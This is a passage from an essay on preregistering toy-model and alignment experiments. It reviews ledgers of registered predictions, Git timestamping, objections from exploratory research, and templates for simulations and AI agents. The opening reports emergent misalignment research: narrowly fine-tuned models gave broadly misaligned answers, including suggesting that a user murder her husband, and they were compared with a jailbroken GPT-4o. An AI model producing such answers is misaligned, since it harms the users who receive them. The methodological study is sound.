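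The gap does not undermine the claim that the effect exists. In an extended study in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions. They put the same eight questions to the newer GPT-4.1 and found misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time. Choosing questions that suited GPT-4o cannot easily explain a higher rate in a different model, but the 50 percent figure still depends on which questions they asked.

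Critics on the alignment researchers' forum objected that the large headline rates all involved forking paths, because the team had either selected the questions without explaining how or made them look more like the training data. They also compared the 5.7 percent rate with a reported 5.2 percent for a jailbroken GPT-4o, which had been trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues maintain that jailbroken models do not show the same broad misalignment. They agree that format matters, and found that asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code.

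Another dispute is over what counts as "broad". Other researchers got rates of up to 40 percent by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Critics replied that such advice is already close to the test questions, many of which ask for advice. Defenders answered that recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from suggesting that a user murder her husband. Preregistered questions can settle this only if researchers also state in advance how different the test must be from the training data.

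The original team also surveyed researchers about what they expected, and Betley and colleagues write that the findings surprised even people in the field. Such a survey makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious, but it doesn't measure how common the effect is.

### The "Natural Ungrokking" ledger

Li and Sreedhar published the most complete record of outcomes of any of these projects. They committed each prediction, threshold and falsifier to version control, which stores dated versions of files, and later listed every outcome. Of 42 entries, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. Two of the seven falsifiers were triggered.

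The researchers wanted to explain why their 11.5-million-parameter model learned that "Sue" calls for "she" and then stopped applying the rule. They thought a model keeps a rule if the training text supports it often enough compared with a competing habit, here a general preference for "he". They trained models on simple children's stories, where support for the rule is common, and on web text, where it is much rarer. Then they edited the text to remove or add support.

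| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a smaller training set (pilot) | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Which rules survive in stories and web text | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| The same collapse in public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Frequency theory | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Mechanism of the collapse | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
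| Destroying the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Destroying a second rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **8** | **2 of 7** |

Some passes were easier to get than others. For instance, Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that a trace of added support would not restore the rule, but no amount restored it. One of the 22 passes is a clause that they elsewhere count as part of a larger prediction, the rest of which failed.

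The failures also varied. One prediction about a public model missed by 0.008. Another was that every model trained on web text would end up following the rule less than half the time, but one still followed it 77 percent of the time, which triggered the mechanism falsifier. In experiments on a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", the researchers predicted that the rule would survive when the evidence for and against it was about equal, but it did not.

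Li and Sreedhar applied their validity gates even when this meant discarding a successful prediction. When they removed an intermediate amount of support, the pronoun rule collapsed in all three runs, as they had predicted. But the same edit also damaged unrelated grammatical rules in two of the runs, so they marked both predictions for that condition unscoreable.

#### A headline built on failed predictions

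The paper's main claim is that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore. Li and Sreedhar had predicted the destruction. When they changed every "she" that supported the rule in the stories to "he", the model lost the rule in all three runs.

They had also predicted that the rule would come back if they added enough support to the web text. They added as much as the stories contain, and then three times as much, but the rule did not recover in any run that passed the controls. This triggered the falsifier for restoration. About a third of the added text had arrived after the collapse, so they registered a new experiment that put all of it before that point. They predicted this would work, but it also failed. In one run, the model followed the rule perfectly while the extra text lasted and lost it again afterwards.

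Readers can see from the ledger that the "hard to restore" half of the claim surprised Li and Sreedhar. Without it, they could have presented the whole asymmetry as expected.

However, the ledger cannot show that the two experiments were a fair comparison. To destroy the rule, Li and Sreedhar edited sentences containing the kind of names that appeared in the test. To try to restore it, they added sentences with names that the test did not use, so that the model could not pass by memorizing them. The model had to apply what it learned about some names to others, which the destruction experiment did not require. They also destroyed the rule in one body of text and tried to restore it in another. These differences may explain some of the asymmetry.

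#### Why the frequency theory failed without triggering its falsifier

Li and Sreedhar also registered a more exact theory of which rules survive. For each rule, they counted how often the training text supported it and how often it supported the competing habit, then calculated

support ratio = (supporting events + 1) / (competing events + 1)

They first predicted that, within each group of web-text runs, rules with higher ratios would end with higher accuracy. The correlation was +0.80 for the full web text but −0.50 for each of the two smaller training sets. Each correlation covers only three or four rules, so none is very informative.

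They also predicted that the two gender rules that collapsed would have the lowest ratios. Both had a ratio of 6.94, but the ratios for "a" and "an" (2.50) and for negation (4.85) were lower, and those rules did not collapse.

The falsifier required a more extreme result. In at least one group of runs, the two rules with the lowest ratios had to recover while the two with the highest collapsed. If two of four rules collapse for reasons unrelated to the ratio, they will be the two with the highest ratios only one time in six, so a useless theory would fail to trigger the falsifier five times out of six in each group. Li and Sreedhar's results fell between the order they had predicted and its complete reversal, so both predictions failed without triggering the falsifier.

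The counting method was part of the problem, because it counted only names that the model stores as a single unit and found no girls' names in the web text. Some of the deciding ratios were calculated from as few as five events. Li and Sreedhar could have argued that the predictions were unscoreable, but they recorded them as failures.

Afterwards, they tried a simpler count based on pairs of neighbouring words. The two rules that collapsed had ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1 in either body of text. The count fits the results very well, but they found it after they knew which rules had collapsed.

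The abstract still describes the survival of rules as predictable from how often the text supports them, but does not mention that both tests of the exact theory failed. The destruction experiments provide better evidence for a link with frequency, because removing more of the support for a rule made the model follow the rule less often.

#### The unread replication seeds

Li and Sreedhar trained 18 more models on three new seeds and have not looked at the results. They registered two predictions about these models and plan to score the predictions once, during a "replication week". They will also run the registered test of the revised frequency theory that week. The results could not have influenced the theory because nobody had seen them.

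The new seeds can show whether the same rules collapse again. They are a weaker test of the explanation, because the new models are trained on the same two bodies of text, whose support ratios are already known. If the two gender rules collapse on web text for some other reason, they will probably collapse on the new seeds too, and the revised theory will appear to succeed. Predicting whether a new rule collapses, or whether the same rule collapses in a third body of text, would be a harder test.

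Outsiders also have to trust that Li and Sreedhar haven't looked at the results of the runs, since the two of them hold the files. But repeating the work would take little computing time. One run takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and all the training for the paper took about 36 hours of processor time.

### Other predictions from 2026

A developer working with heavy AI assistance trained small transformers on seven kinds of data, including board games, music and server logs. The developer hypothesized that a network keeps a piece of information only if it needs that information to predict what comes next, and committed predictions for two of the seven before training. The first prediction was that networks solving mazes would lose track of their starting square, but a probe could recover it more often than the threshold allowed.

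The developer then added an exception for information that appears directly in the input. In the second test, a new prediction based on this exception passed, but networks reading server logs also kept a running count they should not have needed. The developer credits the exception with two successes out of two, but only one was a real test, because the maze result had suggested the exception.

#### Forecasting when an ability appears

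Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a small transformer would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. An internal component that attends to the previous word forms before this ability emerges. In 30 runs, when this component appeared predicted when copying would emerge, typically 975 training steps in advance. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on two new setups, where the forecast interval contained the true time in 19 of 20 runs.

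Howe also lists 11 failures, four of which triggered "kill criteria", results that Howe had agreed in advance would end a line of work or refute a claim:

- In one set of arithmetic experiments, no forecasting method could keep false alarms below 5 percent.
- Settings tuned on one task did not work on another.
- A promising probe failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's own intervention.
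- Neither the learning rate nor the batch size alone controlled the delay between the early component and copying.

After the last of these failures, Howe looked back at 80 runs and found that the component usually appeared about 84 percent of the way to the emergence of copying. Howe registered a range based on this figure, and all five new runs fell inside it. The new runs properly tested an idea that came from the earlier ones, but the test was easy to pass because the range was wide enough to cover essentially all 80 earlier runs.

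In one of the other failures, Howe had registered the wrong measure. The plan was to compare forecasting methods by how well they ranked the runs, and on that measure a simple rule based on training loss tied with the internal component. But the loss rule gave only about 50 steps of warning, so it was mostly detecting the ability as it arrived. Howe recorded the failed prediction and then reported the warning times beside it.

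#### Effects of preference training

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested whether training a model to prefer some answers over others damages its other abilities. The model had about four billion parameters, so this is small-scale work rather than toy-model work. Yuan predicted that accuracy on three tasks would change by no more than five percentage points.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Verdict under the registered test |
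|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from financial filings | −0.55 | Preserved |
| Writing structured commands | −3.52 | Not shown to be preserved |
| Sorting queries into categories | −30.16 | Not preserved |

The sorting result triggered the falsifier, and Yuan dropped the claim that all three abilities survive. The plan already required reporting each task separately in that case. A second registered prediction, about which kind of training example the model would learn to separate most strongly, also failed.

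Yuan lists a third "falsified hypothesis", but this was not a registered prediction. In pilot runs, performance on the extraction task had seemed to collapse partway through training because the scoring program marked "1" wrong when the expected answer was "Item 1". Yuan corrected the program before the main runs. Two of the eight main runs exactly repeated pilot runs, so only six were new when Yuan fixed the plan. The verdicts are the same when only those six are counted.

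#### A new interpretation of a registered test

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small language models to measure the effect of a single training example. Some models saw a passage about a real person, and others saw a closely matched passage about an invented one. They had registered a comparison of the two groups to test whether true and false text affect a model differently, and they found no detectable difference (p = 0.509).

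After learning this, the researchers reinterpreted the comparison as a test of whether it matters if the subject appears elsewhere in the training data. They kept the registered measure and statistical test, and disclosed the change. The real person appears four times in the training data and the invented one never does, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two interpretations. Because the result was null, the change did not turn a failure into a success.

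The finding in the title was exploratory. Fifty steps after seeing a passage, models predicted it better than models that had seen the other passage, on all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the advantage. For the invented person, the final measurement would probably have detected an effect of the original size, so there is reasonable evidence that the model lost it. For the real person, the measurement was too noisy to detect an effect that small, and the model may have kept some of it.

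#### A plan for an unclear result

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared when a probe can read information inside a language model with when researchers can use the same internal direction to change the model's answers. The study covered six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun registered one test for a trend with model size and another for a trend over training, and both came out "indeterminate". The confidence interval for the size trend included zero, and only three of the six models showed a clear trend over training, one short of the required majority.

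The plan forbade claiming a general law in this situation, and Xun did not claim one. Xun's main conclusion is that information becomes readable long before it becomes useful for steering. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing along the readable direction had no detectable effect. Xun had specified these measurements in advance, but the conclusion was not one of the two registered hypotheses.

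### How much this record can show

In several of these papers, the main claim differs from what the authors had predicted. Yuan expected no serious damage but found a 30-point drop on one task. Xun's two trends were unclear, and Speck and Shepard's title describes an exploratory result. Li and Sreedhar expected that they could restore the rule. The registrations let readers see which claims survived a test and which the authors formed afterwards.

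This does not show that registration reduced the number of false findings. The researchers all chose to register, so self-selection is a problem here, as it is in medicine and psychology. Nobody has compared their work with similar unregistered studies or estimated how many of the predictions that passed would hold up if another team repeated the experiments.

The sample is probably also incomplete, because a researcher whose predictions all failed could leave the files in a private folder and never write a paper. In parapsychology, outsiders could use the Edinburgh registry to see that 15 of 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results. Nobody can make the same count for toy-model predictions kept in authors' own repositories.

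Few outsiders have checked the smaller projects. For some experiments, Li and Sreedhar used a second scoring program, written from the registered text without reference to the first program's code. This protects against programming errors but not against a badly designed experiment. Emergent misalignment has had much more scrutiny, and several teams have reproduced it in other models. They did this by training and testing models, which they could have done without preregistration.

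### What a Git commit proves about dates

Most of the 2026 projects rely on Git, a version-control program. Each time a researcher saves a version, called a commit, Git calculates a hash from the files, the stated date and the hash of the previous commit. Changing an old prediction therefore changes the hash of every later commit, and anyone who already has a later hash can detect the change.

The hashes do not prove when a prediction was written, because the researcher can set the date to anything. Someone could write a prediction in October, date it June, and rebuild the whole history so that every hash is consistent. Xun's audit log, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, has the same limitation unless someone outside the project received a copy at the time.

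Publishing the commit before the experiment solves much of this problem. A hosting service such as GitHub records when it received the files, and other people can download copies. A third-party registry such as the Open Science Framework goes further by putting its own date on the document and keeping a version the author cannot edit.

| Question | Commit kept on the author's computer | Commit published at the time | Third-party registry |
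|---|---|---|---|
| Did the prediction exist by the stated date? | Not shown | Shown, if the host or someone else recorded its arrival | Shown |
| Has the author changed it since? | Detectable only if someone else has a copy or hash | Detectable from earlier copies | Detectable from the frozen version |
| Had the author already seen the results? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Did the author register other predictions and hide them? | Not shown | Not shown | Visible only if the registry makes all entries public |

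The commits containing Yuan's plan are dated 11 and 18 June 2026, but Yuan first made the repository public on 18 October and acknowledges that nobody independently timestamped the June commits. The public record therefore shows only that the plan existed by October. Howe's repository was public, but Howe notes that no third party registered the predictions.

Li and Sreedhar write that readers can use the released files to verify that each registration came before its data, but readers would also need evidence from outside the project, such as a hosting service's record of when it received the predictions.

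The failed predictions are some evidence that these authors did not backdate their files, since someone inventing predictions after the fact would have little reason to include 12 failures and two triggered falsifiers. But a cheat could add a few failures to look honest, and the failures don't show when any particular successful prediction was written. Depositing the plan with a registry before the first run would take a few minutes and remove the doubt about its date.

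## Whether preregistration suits exploratory and simulation research

Securely dating predictions is useful only if researchers have something definite to predict. Many people who build models or run simulations think they rarely do, or that other safeguards would serve them better.

### Discoveries without a hypothesis

Early research often has no hypothesis worth specifying in advance, and some of its best results are surprises. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a researcher who builds computational models of learning and decision making says most of this work is too exploratory for confirmatory tests, and usually reports p-values only because reviewers and editors require them. *Scientist as a Discoverer and Explorer of Unknown Lands* argues that preregistration would harm experiments whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

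*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate over preregistration in language processing as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. It discusses earlier research on how a multilingual version of BERT applies what it learns in one language to another. The researchers found that this worked even between languages with different scripts, and best between languages with similar structures. The sceptic asks how they could have known beforehand that structure would matter, rather than, say, the languages' ancestry.

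Preregistration limits how researchers may describe a discovery, but it doesn't stop them from making one they didn't predict. As Vaccaro argues, a surprise is more credible when researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered follow-up than when they present it as expected. Recording an expectation can also make a surprise easier to recognise. When their registered predictions failed, Li and Sreedhar learned that their grammatical rule was hard to restore.

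Some reformers would preregister exploratory research too. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, thinks this needs only slight changes to the usual format. *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* proposes separate templates for exploratory and confirmatory experiments on cells and tissue outside the body. An exploratory preregistration for toy-model research might state the question, the kinds of network and a limit on the number of runs. It would show readers how widely the researcher had planned to search, but would contain no prediction to test.

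The objection is therefore weak against researchers who choose to register their final experiment, but stronger against a general requirement. Søgaard and colleagues' sceptic expects supervisors to steer students towards confirmatory projects if registration becomes a badge of honor. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, about 7 percent of participants named the devaluing of exploratory research as a drawback of preregistration, and 13 percent named it as a possible result of making preregistration mandatory. These are opinions, mostly about a hypothetical rule, so they don't show whether exploration would decline.

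### Whether good theory makes timing irrelevant

A second group of critics thinks reformers are fixing the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its statistical model represents the theory. Preregistration doesn't make a model represent the theory any better, and they see little reason to expect it to lead researchers to better theories.

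The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* argues that an explanation may fit small laboratory problems but fail on larger ones, like a calculator that can multiply 2 by 50 but not 86 by 27. The same problem applies to toy models, since a researcher could register every detail of the number-list experiment and still learn nothing about large language models.

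*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that researchers can take a hypothesis from the data and validly test it on the same data, provided the test accounts for how they chose the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of networks, sees which scored higher, and then runs a one-sided test of whether that group is really better. If there is no real difference, a test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive 10 percent of the time, because the researcher would have tested whichever group came out ahead. Requiring a p-value below 2.5 percent brings the rate back to 5 percent.

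Simulations by Devezer and colleagues show that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test. In a million simulated replications, tests that corrected for the choice of direction kept their stated error rate, while tests that ignored it had double the rate. Simulated researchers who registered a test for normally distributed data, and stuck to it when the data had a different distribution, also got too many false positives.

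The mathematics is right, but the correction depends on knowing the rule that led from the data to the hypothesis. The rule is obvious when there are only two possible directions. After a month of looking at training curves, a researcher cannot list every hypothesis that different curves would have suggested, so they cannot calculate the correction. Readers also cannot ask for a correction if they don't know that the data suggested the hypothesis. Testing on new seeds avoids both problems, because the researcher did not use those runs to form the hypothesis.

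Szollosi and colleagues are right that preregistration does nothing for a weak theory. But a good theory does not stop researchers from choosing a favourable metric, so the two problems need separate solutions. Writing a plan may also help more than they expect. *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, values the work of specifying a complete model of how the data arise, simulating data from it, and checking that the planned analysis recovers the parameters used in the simulation. *From Plato to Aristotle* ran a similar check and found that none of its candidate methods could measure the quantity it needed. Researchers could run such a check without registering anything, but a deadline for fixing the plan gives them a reason to do it before the experiment.

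### Plans that go out of date

Model builders try a model, look at where it fails and revise it, so a detailed plan may be obsolete within days. Lee and colleagues (2019) encouraged cognitive scientists to preregister the development, fitting and evaluation of their models. MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019) replied in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful* that preregistration would make researchers explore less, and less creatively. They consider "under-modeling", in which researchers apply a black-box method without exploring the data, as serious a problem as fitting a model to noise. They would instead require researchers to publish raw data and code.

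This is a good argument against committing to a model's details in its first week, but it is less relevant once researchers have a model and want to use it. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* offers a template for that later stage, when researchers use a cognitive model as a measuring instrument to test a hypothesis. The same division works for toy models. Inventing a new probe takes trial and error that nobody could plan, but using the finished probe to compare two training methods is an ordinary experiment.

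MacEachern and Van Zandt's alternative also leaves a gap, because code for the final model doesn't show how many earlier models the researchers discarded. Lee and colleagues had proposed filling this gap with "postregistration", in which researchers record how they developed a model after they have developed it. Palmeri (2019) discusses postregistration in another commentary on their article.

Sticking to a plan can be worse than changing it. Søgaard and colleagues imagine two researchers who both expect the same regularisation technique to work best. Ann finds that a rival works better and reports this as if she had expected it. Bob gets the same result but keeps trying new datasets until his favourite wins. The sceptic prefers Ann's HARKing to Bob's cherry-picking. The other philosopher replies that Ann can simply reclassify her work as exploratory, which would give readers her result without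 a false account of what she expected.

Researchers can also revise an analysis without knowing which result the revision favours. This practice, called blinding, is standard in particle physics, and Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) recommend it in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. In the number-list experiment, a script could label the two groups of networks A and B at random. The researcher could then inspect the curves, improve the rule for failed runs and fix the metric before learning which group was which. Blinding fails if the curves reveal this, as they might if one group trained on the shortest lists first.

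### Experiments that cost a dollar

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) used language models as simulated participants in economic experiments. They questioned the point of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds to run. A doubtful reader can rerun it.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse. At Horton and colleagues' price, a researcher could run 60 versions in half an hour for $60, then publish the code for one of the few that were significant by chance and not disclose the others.

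Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, where researchers can reanalyse published studies with very little effort and registration is now widely endorsed. But endorsement is weak evidence that registration works, and all 100 preregistered meta-analyses that Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues checked departed from their plans.

Quick reruns solve part of the problem, because new seeds will usually expose a lucky result. They don't help if the result is real but appears only in the published version of the experiment. To discover that, a reader would have to understand the code, think of reasonable alternatives and test them, which takes far longer than a 30-second rerun.

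Søgaard and colleagues expect errors to be less dangerous in language processing than in medicine because open research is quickly corrected, but they don't measure how often or how quickly corrections happen. In alignment, several teams reproduced emergent misalignment, but Navaie's pilot found that none of ten papers cited an independent replication. Other researchers probably check striking results much more often than modest ones.

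### Exploring first and registering afterwards

Pawel and colleagues favour preregistering simulation studies but acknowledge that researchers can experiment until something works and only then register it. Their demonstration shows which errors a researcher who did this could introduce. They also say nobody knows whether preregistration would work as well for simulations as it does for studies of people or animals.

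Pawel and colleagues invented AINET, a statistical method that they expected to be useless. It predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. AINET modifies the elastic net, an established method that limits how much weight a prediction gives to each variable. In a preregistered simulation with 128 scenarios, AINET performed almost exactly like the elastic net and no better than logistic regression, a simpler standard method.

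They then made AINET look superior in three steps:

- They changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there was little data for each variable.
- They removed the elastic net, which still did about as well as AINET, from the comparison.
- They reported only the conditions with little data for each variable.

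Pawel and colleagues could have defended every step. For instance, they could have said that the remaining methods still covered a range from simple to flexible, and that journals ask authors to be concise. They note that theorists can similarly study the conditions in which a method is optimal and ignore those in which it fails.

Rerunning the simulation with new seeds would probably not have exposed the trick, because AINET did beat logistic regression on the altered data. The result was misleading because of what Pawel and colleagues left out. They could show the omission because they had registered the original simulation, but a dishonest researcher would have registered only the final version.

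Secret exploration therefore damages some registered tests less than others. A researcher who explores secretly cannot make a lucky result hold on unseen seeds, but can still find unusual conditions that reliably produce a misleading result. To guard against that, readers need to know what the researcher tried before registering. Vaccaro would require authors to disclose this history and to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Authors could still lie, but they would have to do so explicitly.

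In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue, one philosopher suggests requiring registration before data collection. The sceptic replies that this would allow only one registered study for each dataset, and that few language-processing papers introduce new data. Toy-model researchers rarely face that limit, because they can generate new data, such as lists of numbers, for each registration.

### Templates for simulations and models

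Simulation researchers have begun to adapt preregistration to their work. Pawel and colleagues organised their plan with ADEMP, a structure that Morris and colleagues published in 2019. The letters stand for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities a study tries to estimate), methods and performance measures. Siepe and colleagues, who include Pawel, later developed it into a preregistration template called ADEMP-PreReg. Its headings suit toy models well because the researcher must specify how the data are created as well as how they are analysed. Pawel and colleagues also recommend running a small pilot first and publishing dated versions of the plan as it changes.

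#### Two registrations for predictive models

Machine-learning researchers usually develop a model on one part of their data and reserve another part, the test set, for a single final evaluation. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that this doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a question that makes their model look good. In earlier work on how widely posts spread on social media, Hofman and others predicted with nearly 100 percent accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts. When they predicted the number of reposts instead, they explained only about 35 percent of the variation. The first task was easy because few posts reach ten. New data would give similar figures for both tasks, so a researcher who reported only the first would mislead readers even though the result was reproducible.

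Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study twice. Before training, researchers register the question, the outcome, the features, the metrics, the methods they will compare, and how they will construct the test set. They may look at the data beforehand, but not at how the features relate to the outcome. After developing the model and before opening the test set, they register the final model, its settings and seeds, and any changes to the first plan. They don't have to choose the type of model in advance, because that choice does not bias an evaluation on untouched data.

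Six doctoral students tried this in 90-minute sessions. They had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. They first received training data with the outcomes shuffled, which let them study each variable without seeing which ones predicted depression. Several needed reminders to commit to a specific plan. One student registered a way of filling in missing answers and later came to prefer another, but kept to the first because of the registration.

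At the end, Hofman and colleagues asked the students what they would do if the model performed worse than expected on the test set. Three said they would have followed the plan. The other three described changing the model and using the test set again, which would bias the result unless they disclosed it. Five of the six still saw benefits in the procedure.

The study shows that researchers can use the template and that some misunderstand its purpose. It can't show whether the template reduces errors, because it had no comparison group and asked students a hypothetical question. Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to obtain. Toy-model researchers can generate a new test set, so the case for using preregistration to protect one is weaker. They still have reason to fix the question and the metric in advance.

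#### Vaccaro's template for AI agents

Vaccaro's template covers behavioural experiments on language models and the agents built from them. Researchers using it record each model's exact version, the date of access, and settings such as randomness and maximum response length. They include every prompt word for word, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. If another model will grade the answers, they register its version and instructions too. They decide in advance whether to exclude, retry or count refusals.

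In the section on pilot work, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is legitimate, but readers should be told, because the researchers may have kept the prompt that gave the expected answer. Researchers who plan a robustness check must list every prompt or model in the check and report all the results.

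Vaccaro also allows plans that depend on early results, provided researchers write the decision rules first. For example, they might give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20 percent, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90 percent. A toy-model researcher could use a similar rule to choose a list length that networks can learn but do not master immediately.

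Most of the template transfers easily to toy models, with the training code and data generator replacing the model version and prompts. But the case for using it still rests on argument, since Vaccaro does not test whether the template prevents false findings.

### Registering only where errors are costly

Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory research on applications where a mistake could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decision support. Reviewers would have to approve the plan before the work began. Their main concern is that measures against false positives also lead researchers to miss true effects, which is not worthwhile when an error wastes only some computing time.

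This trade-off is less severe for toy models. A registered test may detect fewer real effects than a flexible search, but researchers can usually compensate by training more networks. The proposal also lets researchers avoid registration by calling their work exploratory, which would be harmless only if later readers treated the finding as exploratory too.

Matching the effort of preregistration to the risk of a false claim is still useful in alignment. If a claim about how small networks learn grammar is wrong, other researchers may waste a few weeks. If a developer relies on a false claim that a training method removes deceptive behavior, the consequences could be much worse. The same toy experiment could support either claim, so the case for registering it depends on how its author and readers intend to use the result.

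### Which errors the alternatives catch

| Practice | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Lucky runs and exaggerated effects | Results that hold only in the chosen conditions |
| Reporting the whole multiverse | Conclusions that depend on one choice within the grid | Choices outside the grid, and flaws that every version shares |
| Held-out tasks | Explanations that fit only the task on which the researcher developed them | Flaws in a metric that the researcher uses for every task |
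| Open code and complete logs | Programming mistakes and unreported runs | Runs outside the log, and anything nobody checks |
| Independent replication | Lucky runs, and mistakes in the original code if the new team writes its own | Assumptions that both teams share |
| Preregistration | Changes to the hypothesis, metric or exclusions after the registered run | Exploration before registration, and poor plans |

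AINET would have passed several of these checks. New seeds would have confirmed its advantage over logistic regression, as would an independent team that followed the published design. A team that added the elastic net would have found that AINET was no better than it. Open code would have shown this only if it included the deleted comparison with the elastic net. A full multiverse would have shown it if Pawel and colleagues had kept the elastic net in the grid.

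Bell and Kampman distinguish repeating a result with the original code from testing the conclusion by independent methods. They suggest that machine-learning researchers try to reproduce important findings without the paper's code, which would also expose scoring errors that rerunning the code would repeat.

For toy-model research, the obvious first step is to rerun the experiment with new random seeds, which takes little compute and doesn't require trusting the author's account of how the hypothesis arose. A claim about what networks typically do also needs a multiverse analysis, which tests the effect across a wide grid of reasonable experimental choices. Once readers can see that the effect holds across that grid and on new seeds, a registration date adds little. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* raises the question of whether a preregistered finding is stronger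 evidence than an otherwise identical one that wasn't preregistered.

Preregistration is most useful when the other checks leave room for interpretation, such as when the grid gives mixed results or two reasonable metrics disagree. Preregistration then prevents the author from deciding afterwards which result mattered most. It also complements held-out tasks, since a dated list of tasks prevents a researcher from trying ten and calling the two successful ones held out.

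### A toy-model project in two stages

Researchers could therefore explore freely, then register one short test. Suppose the researcher with the number lists spends three weeks training 400 networks without a plan, while a script saves the settings, seed and result of every run. The researcher changes the architecture, tries three metrics and makes about a dozen comparisons.

One comparison stands out. With strong regularisation, nine of ten networks follow the largest number, while with weak regularisation only three of ten do. The gap of 60 percentage points is probably exaggerated, because the researcher noticed it for its size. The researcher therefore plans a test that could detect a gap half as large, and files this registration:

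| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Strong regularisation makes these networks more likely to follow the largest number |
| History | 400 networks, three metrics and about a dozen comparisons, with the full log attached |
| New runs | 80 unseen seeds, 40 for each strength of regularisation |
| Scoring | A network follows the largest number if it gives that number on more than 80 percent of the test lists at step 10,000; failed runs count as not following it |
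| Prediction | At least nine more networks follow the largest number under strong regularisation than under weak |
| Falsifier | If the difference is three networks or fewer, or goes the other way, I withdraw the claim |
| Anything in between | I report the claim as unresolved |
| Held-out task | The same test on lists of letters, which I have not used so far; if the prediction fails there, I limit the claim to numbers |

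Before filing the plan, the researcher runs the analysis on invented results to check the scoring program and see how often each verdict would occur. If the true rates are 75 percent with strong regularisation and 45 percent with weak, the prediction succeeds about 80 percent of the time, and the researcher wrongly withdraws the claim about 2 percent of the time. If the true rate is 60 percent in both groups, the researcher withdraws the claim about 79 percent of the time and wrongly confirms it about 3 percent. The test is therefore fairly severe, at least against the possibility that the original gap was luck.

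The test is much less severe against the possibility that the effect depends on one width or learning rate. The researcher could improve this by replacing the 40 seeds at one setting with five seeds at each of eight combinations of width and learning rate. Each strength of regularisation would still have 40 networks, but the comparison would cover a small multiverse of settings. Five seeds would be too few for firm conclusions about any one combination.

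#### The added cost

If training 20 networks takes four hours, each takes about 12 minutes. The 400 exploratory networks then need 80 hours of computing, and the 160 registered ones (80 for numbers and 80 for letters) add 32 hours, or 40 percent. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the extra computing costs only $64. Dropping the held-out task would halve that.

Preregistering a claim might take about 12 hours of the researcher's time, or 5 percent of a six-week project. Setting up the log might take an hour, writing the plan and testing the analysis a day, and comparing the finished paper with the plan half a day. Ideas that fail during exploration add almost no work, because the researcher registers only a claim that seems worth publishing.

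These are rough assumptions, and researchers disagree about how much work preregistration adds. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that it added little in their own experience. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered their own work, and summarised the results as "better science but more work". Most of the reported experiences and expectations were positive, but people who dislike preregistration may have been less likely to take part. Lakens (2025) cites another survey in which time was the main barrier. The first attempt will probably take longest, because making decisions before an analysis requires practice, as *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* points out.

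Registered tests are more expensive with larger models. If each run cost $1,000, the 160 registered runs would cost $160,000, which few researchers could afford. The rest could register a smaller test that would detect only large effects, or set aside some of the runs they had already planned and not look at the results until they had filed their predictions.

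## How preregistration changes what gets published

Before registering a prediction, researchers want to know whether they could still publish if it failed. Preregistration alone binds only the author, so a journal can still prefer positive results unless it accepts the study before the results exist.

Registered Reports combine a binding plan with acceptance before the results are known, but a journal can adopt either practice alone. If a researcher files a plan and submits the finished paper in the usual way, the editor still sees the result before deciding. Hiding the results during review prevents this, but the author may still have picked the analysis after seeing the data.

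### Why early acceptance removes the payoff

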